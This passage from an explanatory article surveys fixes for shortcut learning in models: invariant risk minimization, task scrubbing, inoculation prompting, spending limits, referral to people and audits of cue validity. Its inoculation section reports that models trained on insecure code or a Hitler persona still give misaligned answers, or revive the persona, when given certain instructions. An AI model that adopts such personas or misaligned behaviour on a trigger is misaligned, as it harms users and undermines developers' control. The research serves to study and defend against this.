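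The method that worked most consistently for Delzer and Bender creates new conflict cases. It alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher, such as a human expert, then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, the model was responding to something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This can work even when the original data contain no conflicts.

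### Look for cues that stay valid everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. It looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, in the hope that a relation that holds in all of them will also hold in a new one.

Suppose the address has a validity of 0.95 in one country and 0.85 in another, and the purchase order has 0.80 in both. The best log-odds weight for the address is 2.94 in the first country and 1.73 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. IRM would drop the address and keep the order, even though the address is the better cue in both countries. That makes sense only if the company expects to enter a country where the address is a much worse cue.

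Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can also fail to find the stable cue. For linear models, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that it succeeds if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer environments, a rule that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best invariant rule. For nonlinear models, IRM fails unless the training environments come close to covering the environments where the model will be used. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that several invariant rules may exist, and the one that does best in training may do badly elsewhere.

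Methods designed for new environments have had modest results on standard benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews evidence that well-tuned ordinary training beats many of them. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models had to recognise objects in a style of picture absent from their training, such as sketches. Ordinary training averaged 83.8%, IRM 81.1%, and the best of the other listed methods 86.4%. A company should therefore include ordinary training in any comparison and not expect a newer method to gain more than a few points over it.

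Task scrubbing, from *When Listening Becomes Easier*, has the more limited aim of making images an unstable guide to the task, so that a robot policy learns to rely on the instruction. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the images alone, and the visual part of the policy learns to make the classifier fail. With swapped camera angles, the π0 policy's shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero and its success rose from zero to 48%, with almost no drop in success on the original pairings. For its successor, π0.5, one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The method also still needs conflict trials, which the researchers used to set the strength of the scrubbing.

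### Explain the shortcut away during training

Sometimes the training answers demonstrate the unwanted behaviour, and correcting them all would cost too much. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the answers unchanged, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and removes that instruction after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) on a shortcut in restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the relation.

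Some models were trained with an added sentence saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best such sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Sentences about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much worse. This is probably because a model can produce the training answers by following the sentence, so training changes its default behavior less. The blocking effect in the maze agents is similar.

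The method requires the developer to know the shortcut and describe it well. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made an instruction much less effective. They recommend choosing instructions that strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour from the model before it is trained. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused.

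Inoculation can also tie the behaviour to a context. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, still brought out misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code by telling them "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated against the Hitler persona adopted it nearly every time when given the exact training instruction, far more often than models without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona in some models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applies inoculation earlier in training, reports that mentioning a quarantine raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on one set of tests.

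The other fixes that Dubiński and colleagues tried had a similar weakness, to differing degrees. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to answer in a code format. That is ten times the rate without the format, but still low.

A later refinement reduces the problem by bringing back conflict cases. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of training examples without the unwanted behaviour and paired them with varied ordinary instructions. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. The unwanted behaviour appeared less often than with plain inoculation in all six set-ups, though an explicit request still produced it. Letting bad examples into the clean set did much more harm than leaving good ones out,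 so a developer should include only clearly clean examples.

### Keep the cue but limit what it decides

A company that cannot retrain its model can restrict it to cases where the cue is safe. In the earlier example, breaking into a mailbox costs a fraudster $5,000 and raises the chance of being paid by the address-only agent from 10% to 100%. If the agent can pay at most $5,000 without human approval, the break-in adds at most $4,500 to the fraudster's expected payment, which is less than it costs. The limit has to apply to each supplier's total, because a fraudster could otherwise send several small invoices from one mailbox.

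The model could also ask for help in unfamiliar cases. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that could hand control to an expert when it was unsure of its next action. The expert was another agent, trained with the coin in random places. Asking for help always improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than asking when unsure, and about as well as asking when the best detector flagged an unusual observation.

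To see why, the researchers trained a separate controller on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the game's images, it asked 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never without it. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked less often with the coin in view than without it. The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin, so it could not detect that the coin was in the wrong place.

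*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

The payment agent shows how this can happen. Suppose it uses the majority rule, but when the address disagrees with both other cues, it passes the request to a person, who is always right. The table covers 1,000 requests, half of them genuine, before and after fraudsters' addresses start to look as good as genuine ones.

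| What the agent refers | Frauds paid before the takeover | Frauds paid after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 164 |
| Requests where the address disagrees with both other cues | 18 (100 referred) | 162 (340 referred) |
| The same number, chosen at random | 32 | 108 |

Referring doubtful cases halves the frauds paid while conditions stay the same, but barely reduces them after the takeover. The frauds that get through then have a familiar address and at least one other good cue, so the agent does not class them as doubtful. Referring a mix of doubtful and random cases protects in both situations. The jump from 100 to 340 referrals is also a sign that something has changed.

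### Audit the cue's validity in use

Random referrals also provide cases with known answers, which the company can use to check whether the address still works. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in validity from 0.90 to 0.80, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The usual approximation for a one-sided test gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.90 − 0.80)]² ≈ 69

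where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. An exact count is slightly less favourable. With 69 cases and an alarm at 12 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is 4% and the chance of catching the fall is 75%. A company that repeats this test with new cases every month has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm should lead to a larger sample before it leads to retraining.

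Smaller falls take many more cases to detect. A fall to 0.85 takes about 253, while a fall to 0.70 takes about 20. Checking the cue also takes far fewer cases than checking the agent's accuracy. When the address cue falls to 0.80, the majority rule's accuracy falls only from 92.8% to 89.6%, and detecting that takes about 455 cases. The sample must include refused requests as well as paid ones, because otherwise it will miss honest suppliers with new addresses.

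A random sample can miss a fall in a cue's validity that affects only rare cases. Suppose the address becomes worthless for invoices in foreign currencies, which make up 2% of requests. Its overall validity drops from 0.90 to 0.892, and a random sample would need about 8,900 cases to detect this reliably. A sample of 69 has a 25% chance of containing no such invoices. If the company samples these invoices separately, it needs only eight, with an alarm at three or more errors. But it has to suspect the currency first, so it should divide its audit by every feature that might matter and allow for more false alarms as the number of tests grows.

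### Correct the reasoner or redesign the environment?

The two schools of psychology tend to recommend different remedies for people's mistakes. Researchers who study biases have often tried to correct the reasoner, for example by teaching statistics or warning about a particular error. Gigerenzer and his colleagues prefer to change how the information is presented, for example by replacing percentages with counts of patients in the disease question. The division is not strict, since nudges, which change the setting in which people choose, grew largely out of research on biases.

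Reweighting, scrubbing and inoculation all correct the model, and they can overcorrect. For example, training models to resist misleading hints also made them ignore correct ones. Another option is to change the input so that the core cue is easier to use, as a better format does. Hermann and colleagues' networks relied less on the background when the bird was larger. The company could have its software look up each purchase order and print the result at the top of the request, so that the agent doesn't have to search for it.

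If the agent neglects a cue that is hard to extract, making that cue more visible takes little effort and is worth trying early. It will not help if the two cues always agreed in training, because a more visible purchase order still gives the agent no evidence that the address can mislead. Developers can also change the environment in which the agent learned and train it again, an option psychologists lack.

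### From diagnosis to remedy

If a model relies on a cue no more than the cue's validity justifies, and the company has good reason to expect that validity to last, removing the cue only lowers accuracy. The company should still audit the cue, and should keep it only while the errors it causes are tolerable.

| Diagnosis | What to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance matches the cue's validity, which should last | Leave the shortcut alone and audit it | The fall affects only rare cases |
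| The reward itself favours the wrong answer | Correct the reward before anything else | Nobody knows which rewards are wrong |
| Two cues always agreed in training | Add conflict cases, or use minimax regret if a simulator can produce them | Poor estimates of regret |
| Conflict cases exist but are rare | Reweight the groups | Too few cases, or lower accuracy on ordinary ones |
| The core cue is hard to extract | Present it more prominently | The cues never disagreed in training |
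| Training answers show a known bad habit | Inoculate, and keep clean examples under ordinary instructions | The habit returns in similar contexts |
| Someone can profit by faking the cue | Limit what the cue can authorise | Many small attacks |
| Retraining is not possible yet | Restrict use, and refer both doubtful and random cases to people | Confident errors that nobody samples |
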